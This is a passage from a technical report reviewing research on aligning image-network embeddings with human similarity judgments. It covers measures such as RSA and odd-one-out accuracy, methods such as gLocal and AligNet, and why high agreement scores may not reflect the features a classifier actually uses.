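Having few classes is not enough by itself, because the content of the distinctions also matters. When Mehta and Bonner divided the images by raw pixel values, the resulting networks matched recordings from higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. Handmade categories based on meaning gave results similar to those from classes supplied by another network, so the new networks didn't just inherit their similarities from that network. Demircan and colleagues likewise found that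 concepts such as "small animals" usually improved agreement more than textures and object parts did.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 result that ViT-B/16 agreed with people better after training on more categories. But ImageNet-21K also contains more images, whereas Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels. The 2022 paper also counted individual choices, while Mehta and Bonner used RSA, whose scores can be high even if a network's similarities within each broad category are poor.

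Beating CLIP is also less impressive here because Mehta and Bonner's RSA scores use unmodified embeddings, and CLIP's unmodified embeddings had already scored below AlexNet's on THINGS in 2022. CLIP's advantage appeared only after the transformation.

The THINGS result isn't a good enough reason to replace a bird classifier's embedding with one of these networks. If one of the eight classes contained all the birds, training wouldn't require the network to separate a Caspian Tern from an Elegant Tern, and the nearest neighbors of either could be almost any bird.

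### Language

Captions and other text describe what objects are for and where people find them, so learning from language might bring a network's similarities closer to people's. In their 2022 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the THINGS triplets by the feature that best explained people's choice, such as being an animal or being related to sports. Networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports-related and royal objects. People may put a crown with a throne because they know that both belong to a monarch, even though the two don't look much alike. On sports-related objects, networks trained with captions did much better than those trained on ImageNet, which is some evidence that language helps.

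However, ViT-G/14, which learned from category labels instead of captions, did about as well on these objects and scored slightly higher than CLIP after the transformation. A large and varied training set could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of language. Without the transformation, the networks trained on captions were among the worst on vehicles.

Models that learn from text alone also agree with people about similarity to a surprising degree. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs from six sets of sensory data. The ratings correlated with people's on every set and reproduced the color wheel, in which red lies next to both orange and purple. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that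 models based on large language models best accounted for people's similarity judgments.

But models trained only on language failed to recover the features tied to the senses and movement, according to *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words.

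Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, found a related difference on the THINGS objects. They asked two models, both long since replaced by newer ones, 4.7 million odd-one-out questions each. GPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Du and colleagues then fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's answers, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people.

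The models and people shared many dimensions, including ones for animals, food and vehicles. Only people had separate dimensions for red, white, black and several shapes. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Gemini had access to the colors in the photographs, so a lack of visual input can't fully explain the difference. Its answers apparently depended more on what the objects were.

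Du's embeddings predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's held-out choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, close to the 64.1% for people. Each figure measures how well an embedding predicts further choices by the model or people whose answers it was fitted to, not how well the models agree with people.

### Asking a model and reading its embedding

A vision-language model can also rate similarity directly, as a person does in an experiment. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several of these models rate all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. For comparison, they calculated Euclidean distances between the same photographs in the embeddings of CLIP and of ordinary classifiers.

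Researchers reduced each set of similarities to an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched it to fit a space based on human ratings. They then checked how closely the dimensions matched, including those for lightness, grain size and shininess.

A second test used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. The prediction works like a nearest-neighbor vote in which every known example counts and closer examples count for more.

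| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | – | 83.5% |
| Ratings by GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Ratings by Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Ratings by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Ratings by Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP embedding | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 embedding | 0.54 | 55.0% |

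All four models that gave ratings did better than the two embeddings on both tests. But the tests ranked the models differently. Qwen correlated most strongly with the human dimensions but predicted people's sorting much worse than GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o's ratings predicted the sorting better than human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human similarity. Most pairs had received only one or two human ratings, so the human space was imprecise. When they added five more human-rated features and let all the dimension weights vary, GPT-4o's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 0.6.

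Larger models tended to agree with people more in this study, with some exceptions, whereas size made no difference in 2022. The results don't directly contradict each other, because a model's rating also depends on how well it follows instructions and compares two pictures. Larger models may be better at both without having more human-like embeddings.

Hue, from red to green, was the embeddings' weakest dimension, with correlations of 0.09 for CLIP and 0.01 for ResNet-50. The embeddings may still capture hue, since reducing them to eight dimensions may have hidden it. GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers allowed its space ten dimensions instead of eight.

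Sanders and colleagues think the ratings did better because a vision-language model processes the two pictures together, while an embedding represents each picture separately. But the models that produced the ratings also differ from CLIP and ResNet-50 in size and training, so a fairer test would compare ratings and embeddings from the same model.

Du and colleagues calculated two tables of similarities between 48 objects for each model, one from the model's odd-one-out answers and one from the cosines between its embeddings.

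| Correlation | Qwen2-VL 7B (images and text) | Llama 3.1 (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the answers and the cosines | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Between the answers and people's similarities | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Between the cosines and people's similarities | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Prompting a model therefore does not measure the same thing as reading its embedding. For Qwen2-VL, the two measures share only about 14% of their variance, and the prompted answers agree with people far better than the embedding does. For Llama, the two measures agree with people almost equally well but only moderately with each other, so they must capture partly different aspects of human similarity judgments.

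An embedding may do worse than a model that processes the images together mainly because nobody trained the embedding's cosines to match human similarity. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on human judgments for TPIPS, the version that processed images together was only slightly more accurate, so processing them together probably isn't the whole reason for Qwen2-VL's gap.

Prompting also doesn't produce high agreement for every kind of item. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* describes a test with 32 images of one shape in different materials. GPT-4o and a group of 18 people made the same choice on 47% of 1,193 triplets, where guessing would give 33%. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the 18 people agreed with one another. It is also hard to tell whether it is much worse than GPT-4o's results on rocks, because it counts single choices,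 while the rock study's strongest correlations came from averages over many pairs. The rock study's correlations for individual pairs were only modest.

Newer commercial models still have trouble with some simple comparisons. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. The models' similarity ratings for familiar objects may therefore rely partly on recognizing them, and recognition would help less in comparing two unusual shadows on chest X-rays.

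The embedding's score is usually the relevant one for a neighbor-based explanation, because the system finds neighbors by their distance in the embedding. Choosing neighbors by a vision-language model's ratings would raise the same worry about persuasion as choosing them by a separate perceptual metric.

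## Training an embedding to agree with people

A linear transformation raised CLIP's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 46.7% to about 60%, probably by changing how much weight each feature gets. Some methods for correcting these weights multiply a finished network's embeddings by a matrix, and others retrain the whole network. All of them aim for a human-aligned embedding, meaning one trained or transformed to agree more closely with people.

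### A single matrix

In their 2022 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues replace each embedding *x* with *Wx*, where *W* is a square matrix. For an embedding of 768 numbers, *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 adjustable numbers. It can stretch a dimension, shrink it or mix it with others. The researchers use the softmax to turn dot products of the transformed embeddings into probabilities, and look for the *W* that minimizes

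loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(pair the person kept together) + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W)

The first part is the likelihood loss described earlier. The second is a penalty that keeps the entries of *W* small, so that *W* is less likely to fit quirks of the training choices. The researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing several values on data not used for fitting.

Each photograph appears in more than 2,000 of the 1.46 million triplets in the first THINGS release. If the researchers held out triplets at random, almost every test photograph would also appear in training. The fitted *W* could then score well by moving those photographs to suitable places, even if it didn't work for new images.

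Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore divide the 1,854 objects into two sets, fit *W* to triplets from one set and test it on triplets from the other. This leaves much less test data, because all three objects in a test triplet must come from the held-out set. If half the objects were held out, for example, only about one in eight random triplets would qualify.

A matrix fitted to THINGS also improves agreement on other tasks. CLIP's RSA score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 on King's arrangements and from 0.36 to 0.73 on Cichy's, even though the fitting used no answers from either study. But the best transformed networks reach only about 61% on THINGS, compared with 64% for an embedding fitted directly to people's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't try nonlinear transformations, which might close some of that gap.

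### What the matrix does to neighbors

When a person compares a tern, a truck and a teapot, the shape of the tern's bill doesn't affect the choice. *W* can therefore shrink the dimensions that separate one tern from another, which lowers the penalty without raising the first part of the loss.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for body shape and one for bill color. A new photograph of a tern is at (5, 2), and two training photographs are at (4.6, 2) and (5, 1). The first is nearer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 1. If *W* shrinks the second number to a tenth of its size, the distances become 0.4 and 0.1, so the nearest neighbor is now the bird with a different bill color.

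In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they checked whether the nearest neighbor in CLIP's original embedding was still the nearest after the transformation with the simple penalty, which they call the naive transform. The nearest neighbor stayed the same for only 12.2% of the images.

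They also list the pairs of objects whose distances changed most. In the original embedding, a cat was closer to a traffic light (cosine distance 0.285) than an otter was to a warthog (0.305). After the naive transform, the cat and the traffic light were 1.379 apart, and the otter and the warthog 0.006. Most people would find the new order more sensible, but the otter and the warthog are now almost at the same point. An embedding that barely separates those two animals probably can't separate similar species reliably.

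A measure based on broad categories can miss this damage. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2024) applied the naive transform to six vision transformers. The study linked each image to its ten nearest neighbors and traced the shortest path between pairs of images from the same broad category, such as two animals. The convexity score is the average share of images along these paths that belong to that category. A path from one tern to another can stay among animals even if each tern's nearest neighbor has changed from a tern to a gull. On average, the transform raised agreement on THINGS by 13.7 percentage points and convexity by 3.1 points, though convexity fell slightly for one network.

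An ordinary classifier's labels needn't change either, since its final layer can cancel any reversible *W*, just as it can cancel the rescaling described earlier. But a nearest-neighbor classifier's labels can change, because they depend on which examples are closest, and *W* can alter that.

### Keeping the original neighborhoods

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) propose a transformation called gLocal, short for "global-local", which changes the loss in two ways. The first change replaces the old penalty, which pulls every entry of *W* toward zero, with one that pulls *W* toward a matrix that multiplies every dimension by the same number. For example, doubling every dimension carries no penalty, since it leaves the order of all distances unchanged. Dimensions that don't affect the THINGS choices now tend to keep their relative size.

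The second change is a term for local structure. For each ImageNet image, the researchers divide its cosines with all the other images by a number called the temperature, then apply a softmax to turn them into probabilities. They do this once with the original embedding, giving *p*, and once with the transformed one, giving *q*. The local term is the average of −*p* ln(*q*) over all pairs, which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. At a temperature of 0.1, one of the values they tried, an image with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.6, so close neighbors matter most.

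The full loss is

loss = (1 − α) × human choices + α × local structure + λ × new penalty

where α controls how much the original neighborhoods count. For two CLIP models, the researchers got the best agreement with α at 0.1.

They also tested the embeddings on few-shot learning and anomaly detection. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learned from five labeled examples per class. In anomaly detection, the system had images of one normal class and had to flag images from any other. It scored each new image by its average cosine distance to its five nearest neighbors in the normal class. The anomaly result in the table is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal image, averaged over several datasets.

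| Test of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, held-out THINGS objects | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| RSA, King's arrangements | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| RSA, Cichy's arrangements | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| RSA, Peterson's ratings | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbor | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
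| Anomaly detection, average | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

gLocal gives up almost none of the agreement and keeps far more of the neighbors. Most of this improvement comes from the new penalty, because a version without the local term still preserved the nearest neighbor for 73.7% of images. The naive transform improved anomaly detection even though it badly damaged few-shot learning, probably because many anomalies come from a clearly different class and are easy to detect from broad categories.

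gLocal helped most under distribution shift, when the test images differ systematically from the training images. In Entity-13, a classifier learns 13 broad categories from some of their subcategories and then has to recognize others. CLIP's accuracy on this test rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. In an anomaly test with a similar shift, its score rose from 73.7% to 87.1%.

Networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs benefited much less. ResNet-50 improved from 49.3% to 59.2% on Entity-13, but its few-shot accuracy fell from 48.0% to 44.8% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and from 54.0% to 51.5% on textures. Its anomaly score on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7% to 89.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues report almost no effect on these networks' few-shot accuracy outside the Entity tests, but their results include a drop of over seven points for AlexNet on scenes. They suspect that ImageNet classifiers haven't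 learned some of the concepts that underlie human similarity judgments, in which case no linear transformation could recover them. The bird classifier from the beginning of the report is also a ResNet-50, so CLIP's gains may not carry over to it.

The 2023 paper also shows the ten nearest neighbors of nine ImageNet photographs in the original embedding and after naive and gLocal alignment. The original and gLocal lists were generally similar and reflected pose, color and the number of objects. The naive lists often differed from both and seemed to reflect only what kind of thing the photograph showed. Where the closest neighbors differed, the researchers considered gLocal's "arguably better matches" than the naive ones.

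They made that judgment themselves and used only nine photographs. They also required every neighbor in a list to come from a different class, so the lists don't show what happens among photographs of the same species. When Fu and colleagues tested DreamSim, they asked people to choose among retrieved neighbors, but that experiment compared whole metrics and didn't isolate the effect of training one network on human judgments.

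### A teacher for other networks

A matrix can only reweight and mix what a network has already computed. Changing the network itself takes far more than 1,854 photographs, and human judgments are expensive. In their 2024 paper, which *Nature* published in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead used one network to generate approximate human judgments for training others. The first network is the teacher, the others are students, and the method is called AligNet. It has four steps:

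1. Fit a linear transformation of the teacher's embedding to the THINGS judgments. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images with captions.
2. Calculate the transformed embeddings of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and sort the images into clusters.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the probability that the teacher assigns to each pair.
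4. Fine-tune the students until their probabilities for these triplets are close to the teacher's.

In the first step, the teacher learns from estimates of people's uncertainty instead of single choices. Most THINGS triplets have only one response, so nobody can simply count the votes. A statistical model called VICE uses the responses to all the triplets to estimate how people would divide on each one. If *p* is the estimated share for a pair and *q* is the teacher's probability, the loss for a triplet is

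loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum covers the three pairs. When people split 60%, 30% and 10%, a teacher with exactly those probabilities has a loss of zero. One with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 0.96, even though it makes the most popular choice. The fourth step uses the same kind of loss, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. It also adds a penalty for moving the student's parameters away from their original values, which helps to preserve fine structure.

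The transformation raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The students also improved, with their scores on the coarse triplets in Levels rising from 36.1–57.4% to 65.7–68.6%. Their uncertainty became more like people's too. The correlation between a student's uncertainty about a coarse triplet and the time people took to answer it rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Gains on fine triplets were smaller. Most students started between 46.0% and 57.7% and ended between 58.9% and 62.9%. DINOv1, an earlier network trained without labels, started at 62.9%, and the paper gives the same figure after training. The THINGS choices contain little information about differences within a category, so some of the other students' improvement on fine triplets may come from what SigLIP had already learned from captions.

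After fine-tuning, images of the same kind of thing were generally closer together, and images from different broad categories were farther apart. One ImageNet classifier originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds, but after fine-tuning it placed them closer to other animals. In a follow-up study of cases where an aligned network and a comparison network without human alignment differed on similarity, every participant's judgments matched the aligned network's more often.

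Fine-tuning also helped with other tasks. In classification from a single labeled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases across ten datasets, including ones of birds and flowers. Accuracy also improved for every network on four tests of distribution shift, and it rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

The lizard example shows why the classifier has to use the aligned embedding too. If a classifier built on the old embedding mistakes a lizard for a fruit because of its color, the lizard's neighbors in the aligned embedding would mostly be animals, which would hide the reason for the mistake, as in the ibex example. Switching the classifier to the aligned embedding would avoid this mismatch but could change its predictions.

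### Similarity that depends on context

After any of these methods, two images still have one fixed similarity. Born and colleagues let the similarity change with a context image, such as the deer that led people to group a horse-drawn cart with a dog instead of a canoe. They first apply a linear transformation and scale every embedding to length 1. The similarity of images *i* and *j* in context *c* is then the dot product

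s(i, j | c) = (B_c xᵢ) · (B_c xⱼ)

where *B_c* is a matrix that a small added network calculates from the context image's embedding. It reduces each 768-number embedding to 16 or 32 numbers, so the context determines which features count. As in the earlier methods, the training loss is based on people's choices, and penalties keep the result close to the original cosine similarity.

Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million trials and tested it on 125,710 others, using both original networks and their AligNet versions.

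| Network | No added training | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The first column is also another test of AligNet, which was trained without any of these judgments. AligNet raised the scores of all three networks, with the largest gain for ViT, the ImageNet classifier. Adding context raised every score by another 7 to 10 points compared with a fixed transformation.

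These gains may overstate how well the model captures changes in similarity. People had picked the two images most similar to the context image, and Born and colleagues labeled a rejected image as the odd one out. A model could therefore find the answer by comparing each image with the context, without judging how similar the three images are to one another. Their formula allows this because, if *B_c* is a single row containing the context's embedding, the similarity of two images is the product of their similarities to the context. With the deer at (1, 0), the dog's similarity to the deer is 1, the cart's is 0.71 and the canoe's is 0. The dog and cart have the highest product, so the canoe is the odd one out. The fixed models in the table never receive the context image, so a fairer comparison would include a fixed embedding used to reject the image least similar to the context.

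The test is also easier because Born and colleagues held out trials but not whole objects, so the same photographs can appear in training and testing. They report no results on few-shot learning, anomaly detection or distribution shift, so it is unclear whether context helps with anything besides predicting similarity judgments.

For neighbor-based explanations, the input could serve as the context. The similarity measure might then give more weight to wing shape for a photograph of a tern in flight than for one of a tern on the ground. But unless the classifier reweighted its features in the same way, this would make the examples more convincing without making them more faithful.

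### Training on judgments of appearance

Most of the human choices behind these methods compare different kinds of object, but NIGHTS, DreamSim's training data, compares pictures of the same kind of thing. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sundaram and colleagues (2024) found that networks fine-tuned on NIGHTS did better than the originals at counting objects, finding pictures of a particular object, and dividing an image into its parts. All three tasks depend on details that a person can ignore when telling a bird from a truck. However, Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS lowered agreement with the human choices in THINGS, which reflect coarser similarity.

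Rajabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They used existing recordings of electrical activity on the scalp, rather than new judgments, from ten people who viewed photographs for a tenth of a second each. They trained a network to turn a recording into an image embedding, then searched 200 photographs for the closest match. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. With one version of the network, replacing CLIP's original embedding with one trained on NIGHTS raised accuracy from 28.6% to 42.5%. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 41.9%. Embeddings transformed with gLocal did about as well as the originals.

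Rajabi and her co-authors attribute the difference to the short viewing time, which mainly allows an early impression of shape, orientation and color. NIGHTS judgments reflect such features more than THINGS judgments do. However, the benefit was much less consistent on recordings from a person the system hadn't been trained on. CLIP's average rose from 7.9% to 11.4%, but that of DreamSim's combination of three networks stayed at about 13%.

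Researchers can also start training with human judgments. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes a vision-language model that learns from NIGHTS first, so the judgments influence everything it learns afterward. The gains were largest on tests whose objects overlap with those in NIGHTS. If that pattern holds for other methods, a bird classifier would benefit most from human judgments of birds.

### Whether agreement itself helps

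The studies above changed particular networks and measured the results. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, instead compared 491 computer vision models. They predicted from a mathematical analysis that models with very low or very high agreement would learn better from a few examples than those in between, and the results showed this U-shaped relation. Models with high agreement also performed better under distribution shift and on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning well from limited data.

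A U-shaped curve can't explain why the naive transform failed, even though few-shot learning would get worse on such a curve as a network's agreement rose from low to moderate. The naive and gLocal versions of CLIP agree with people almost equally often on THINGS, at 60.13% and 60.05%, yet their few-shot accuracies are 47.6% and 69.9%. An embedding optimized only for agreement can therefore score high and still be poor at few-shot learning. Dorszewski and colleagues likewise warn that such training can erase properties that the odd-one-out task doesn't need. The models that Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared had not been specifically optimized for agreement, so a high score was more likely to accompany other useful properties.

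The benefits of gLocal may also come from broad categories rather than from anything specific to human judgment. Mehta and Bonner raised agreement in every semantic category they examined by training networks on eight broad classes, without human triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted gLocal to choices that always contradicted people's, and the embedding either stayed the same or became much worse at other tasks, but those choices would usually contradict the broad categories too. A better control would fit the same transformation to triplets generated from category labels alone, then compare its few-shot results and neighbor lists with those of the version fitted to people's choices.

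## What a high agreement score shows about a prediction

A network can get a high agreement score while relying on features that people ignore. A classifier can also base its labels on a part of the embedding that hardly affects the score.

### The same choices from different features

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compares VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, with humans on the odd-one-out task. The researchers ran VGG-16 on 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and used the dot products of its embeddings to compute its choices on 20 million triplets. They then fitted one small embedding to these choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices. The embedding fitted to the network's choices had 70 dimensions, and the one fitted to the human choices had 68.

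Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual (such as "round"), semantic (such as "food-related") or a mixture, without knowing which dimensions came from the network. The dimensions for people were mainly semantic, while VGG-16 had far more visual and mixed ones. Other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP. The raters agreed on about 82% of the dimensions, and a check that used a text embedding instead of raters gave a similar result.

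Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ. The network had a dimension that corresponded to people's "animal" dimension, but some animals scored very low on it, and cages and mesh scored high. Standard techniques for interpreting networks had mostly supported the labels that people gave the network's dimensions, and this kind of mismatch became clear only when the researchers compared the two embeddings directly.

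The researchers also removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the probability of each choice changed. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, and visual or mixed dimensions mattered most for the network's. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on largely different dimensions, and odd-one-out accuracy counts each of these triplets as full agreement.

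The study shows that matching choices can come from different features. But VGG-16's similarities had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in a network whose correlation is close to the noise ceiling.

### How a single pixel can raise the score

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced near-perfect agreement between networks that used completely different features. They trained one copy of VGG-16 normally on CIFAR-10 and other copies on the same images with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class. These other copies learned to use only the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was present and did little better than chance when it was absent.

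The pixel-reading networks differed only in the pixel position assigned to each class. For one network, Dujmović and colleagues put the pixels of two classes close together if the normal network's embeddings of those classes were close. On test images with the pixels, the RSA score between this network and the normal one was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's similarities.

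RSA compares only distances, not the features that produced them. Dujmović and colleagues illustrate this with one system that responds only to an object's shininess and another that responds only to its shape. A balloon and a light bulb are both shiny and round, and a dog is neither. Both systems place the balloon near the bulb and far from the dog, so their similarity tables match. A feature that varies with another in this way is called a confound.

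The researchers had chosen the pixel positions to match the normal network, and real confounds might rarely match so closely. They therefore ran another test with brain recordings from people who had viewed pictures in six categories. They placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things on one side of the image, inanimate things on the other, and faces near other faces. The resulting network matched the brain recordings as well as a network trained on natural photographs. Placing the pixels at random lowered the score significantly.

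Ordinary photographs have a similar hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in shape, color and texture, so a network that used any one of these features could produce roughly the same table. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that confounds explain any published score. Their human data came from brain recordings rather than similarity judgments, but RSA works the same way on both. If most photographs of Caspian Terns have gray water in the background and most photographs of Elegant Terns have sand, a network that uses only the background could match the judgments of people who compare the birds' bills.

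### Varied images and additional metrics

Better tests can still expose the difference. The pixel-reading networks failed when the pixels were missing, and their RSA scores fell too. In a simpler simulation, two fixed formulas gave very similar tables for one set of animals and vehicles and very different tables for another set from the same population. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) urge researchers in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* to test particular explanations by changing the images. For the terns, researchers could swap the water and sand and see whether the network's neighbors depend on the bird or the background.

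Adding more images of the same kind is less useful. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes methods that treat the test images as a sample, so that conclusions extend to the population the images came from. These methods guard against a score that depends on a lucky choice of images, but they don't help if the whole population has the confound, as when nearly every Caspian Tern appears over water.

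A second metric helps only if it responds to something the first one misses. CKA also compares similarity tables, so a confound that raises RSA will often raise CKA too. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) instead proposes decoding a decision about each image from each system's internal activity, then correlating the two systems' decisions image by image. A network that relies on a marker pixel should be equally sure about every image that contains it, while people would be less sure about a blurred or half-hidden animal.

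Even a large dataset doesn't solve the problem if the comparison is too flexible. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* with simulated choices, so they knew which model had generated them. They fitted a full matrix to the embeddings of each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million THINGS choices. Each fitted model then generated simulated choices with as much random variation as people's choices have. Finally, they fitted all 20 original models to each set of simulated choices and checked whether the model that had generated the set predicted it best.

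With 100,000 training triplets, the method correctly identified the model that had generated the choices less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million its accuracy stayed below 80%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. One version of CLIP often scored highest on choices that another model had generated. With 30 models, the method correctly identified even the type of training (with labels, with captions or with neither) only 73.7% of the time.

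Models whose similarities changed most during fitting were the hardest to identify. Less flexible transformations made the right model easier to find but predicted the choices less well. The problem is harder with real human data than in the simulation, because none of the candidate models is a person. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that very different networks match brain recordings about equally well, especially when researchers fit a flexible mapping. A high score for a human-aligned embedding, which has usually been fitted this way, is therefore weak evidence that the original network used human-like features.

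Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen to make them disagree, and restricting the transformations. Either change would make a model that matches people's choices more likely to match their reasons too, but researchers can only vary the features they think of.

A low score is ambiguous too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that embeddings that are equivalent for a task can have different similarity tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in which two small networks that performed the same complex calculation on different inputs looked less similar to each other than to a third that computed only simple features. The paper attributes such results to some features influencing an embedding much more than others.

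### When the label depends on a small part of the embedding

A feature that has little influence on the distances can still decide the label. Suppose a classifier separates Caspian Terns from Elegant Terns using the embedding

(u, 0.01v)

where *u* ranges from 0 to 100 and captures everything people use to judge similarity. The other number, *v*, is a detail that people overlook, and it is either +1 or −1. The classifier ignores *u* and multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000, so its raw score, called a logit, is

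logit = 1,000 × 0.01v = 10v

A positive logit means "Caspian Tern" and a negative one means "Elegant Tern". Photograph A is at (40, 0.01) and photograph B is at (40, −0.01), so they are only 0.02 apart, while a photograph with a *u* of 41 is about 1 away from both. But A has a logit of +10 and B has a logit of −10. With the usual conversion to probabilities, the classifier gives A a 99.995% probability of being a Caspian Tern and B the same probability of being an Elegant Tern.

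Agreement with people would be almost perfect. If *u* is spread evenly and *v* is random, the embedding's odd-one-out accuracy is above 99.99%, and its RSA score is above 0.9999. In a set of 100 photographs, it finds the same nearest neighbor as people more than 99% of the time. Neighbor overlap detected the shuffled categories in the earlier example, but it detects nothing here because the embedding's neighbors are the ones people would choose.

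*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in simulations. RSA had little power to detect a dimension that contributed only a small part of the variation in a similarity table. The paper's method, which separates the table into dimensions before testing each one, detected such dimensions much more reliably.

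Even a correlation of 0.9999 doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can use the same information in two embeddings. If the distances between items are exactly the same in both, it can, because one embedding is then a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the other.

A developer can check how much a small distance could matter. The difference between two photographs' logits is never larger than

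(length of the classifier's weight vector) × (distance between the embeddings)

In the example this is 1,000 × 0.02, or 20, which is the difference between +10 and −10. With more than two species, the relevant weight vector is the difference between the weights for the two species being compared. If a photograph's logit for one species is 5 higher than for another and that vector has a length of 2, every photograph within a distance of 2.5 also gets a higher logit for the first species. If the length is 1,000, this is guaranteed only within a distance of 0.005.

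A weight of 1,000 is extreme, and training often penalizes large weights. But the nearest training photograph is usually more than 0.02 away, and at such distances much smaller weights are enough to give two neighbors different labels.

### Neighbors that vote

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a photograph by a vote of its nearest training photographs. By the triangle inequality, the distances from A and B to any training photograph differ by at most 0.02, so A and B have almost the same neighbors and can't get confident opposite labels. Suppose the nearest 20 of 100 training photographs vote. On average, ten will be Caspian Terns and ten will be Elegant Terns. If one neighbor changes, the label may flip, but the confidence changes by only five percentage points.

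Viewers who see all 20 neighbors learn that the embedding can't reliably tell the two species apart. But if *v* does separate the species, a vote among the neighbors is right only about half the time, while the linear classifier is always right. The vote would need about 100,000 training photographs before the nearest 20 all had the same *v* as the input.

In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues against explaining predictions with similar cases, but regards nearest-neighbor classifiers as one of the few exceptions. Agreement is also more informative about the prediction in this design than in the others. If people would pick the same 20 neighbors as the classifier, they could work out the vote themselves and would get the same label.

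Voting among neighbors prevents a nearly invisible feature from deciding the label, but an irrelevant feature can still decide it by dominating the distances. For example, the vote for a tern may depend on gray water in the images, and a network can match people's choice of neighbors because of such a confound.

### Neighbors looked up after the prediction

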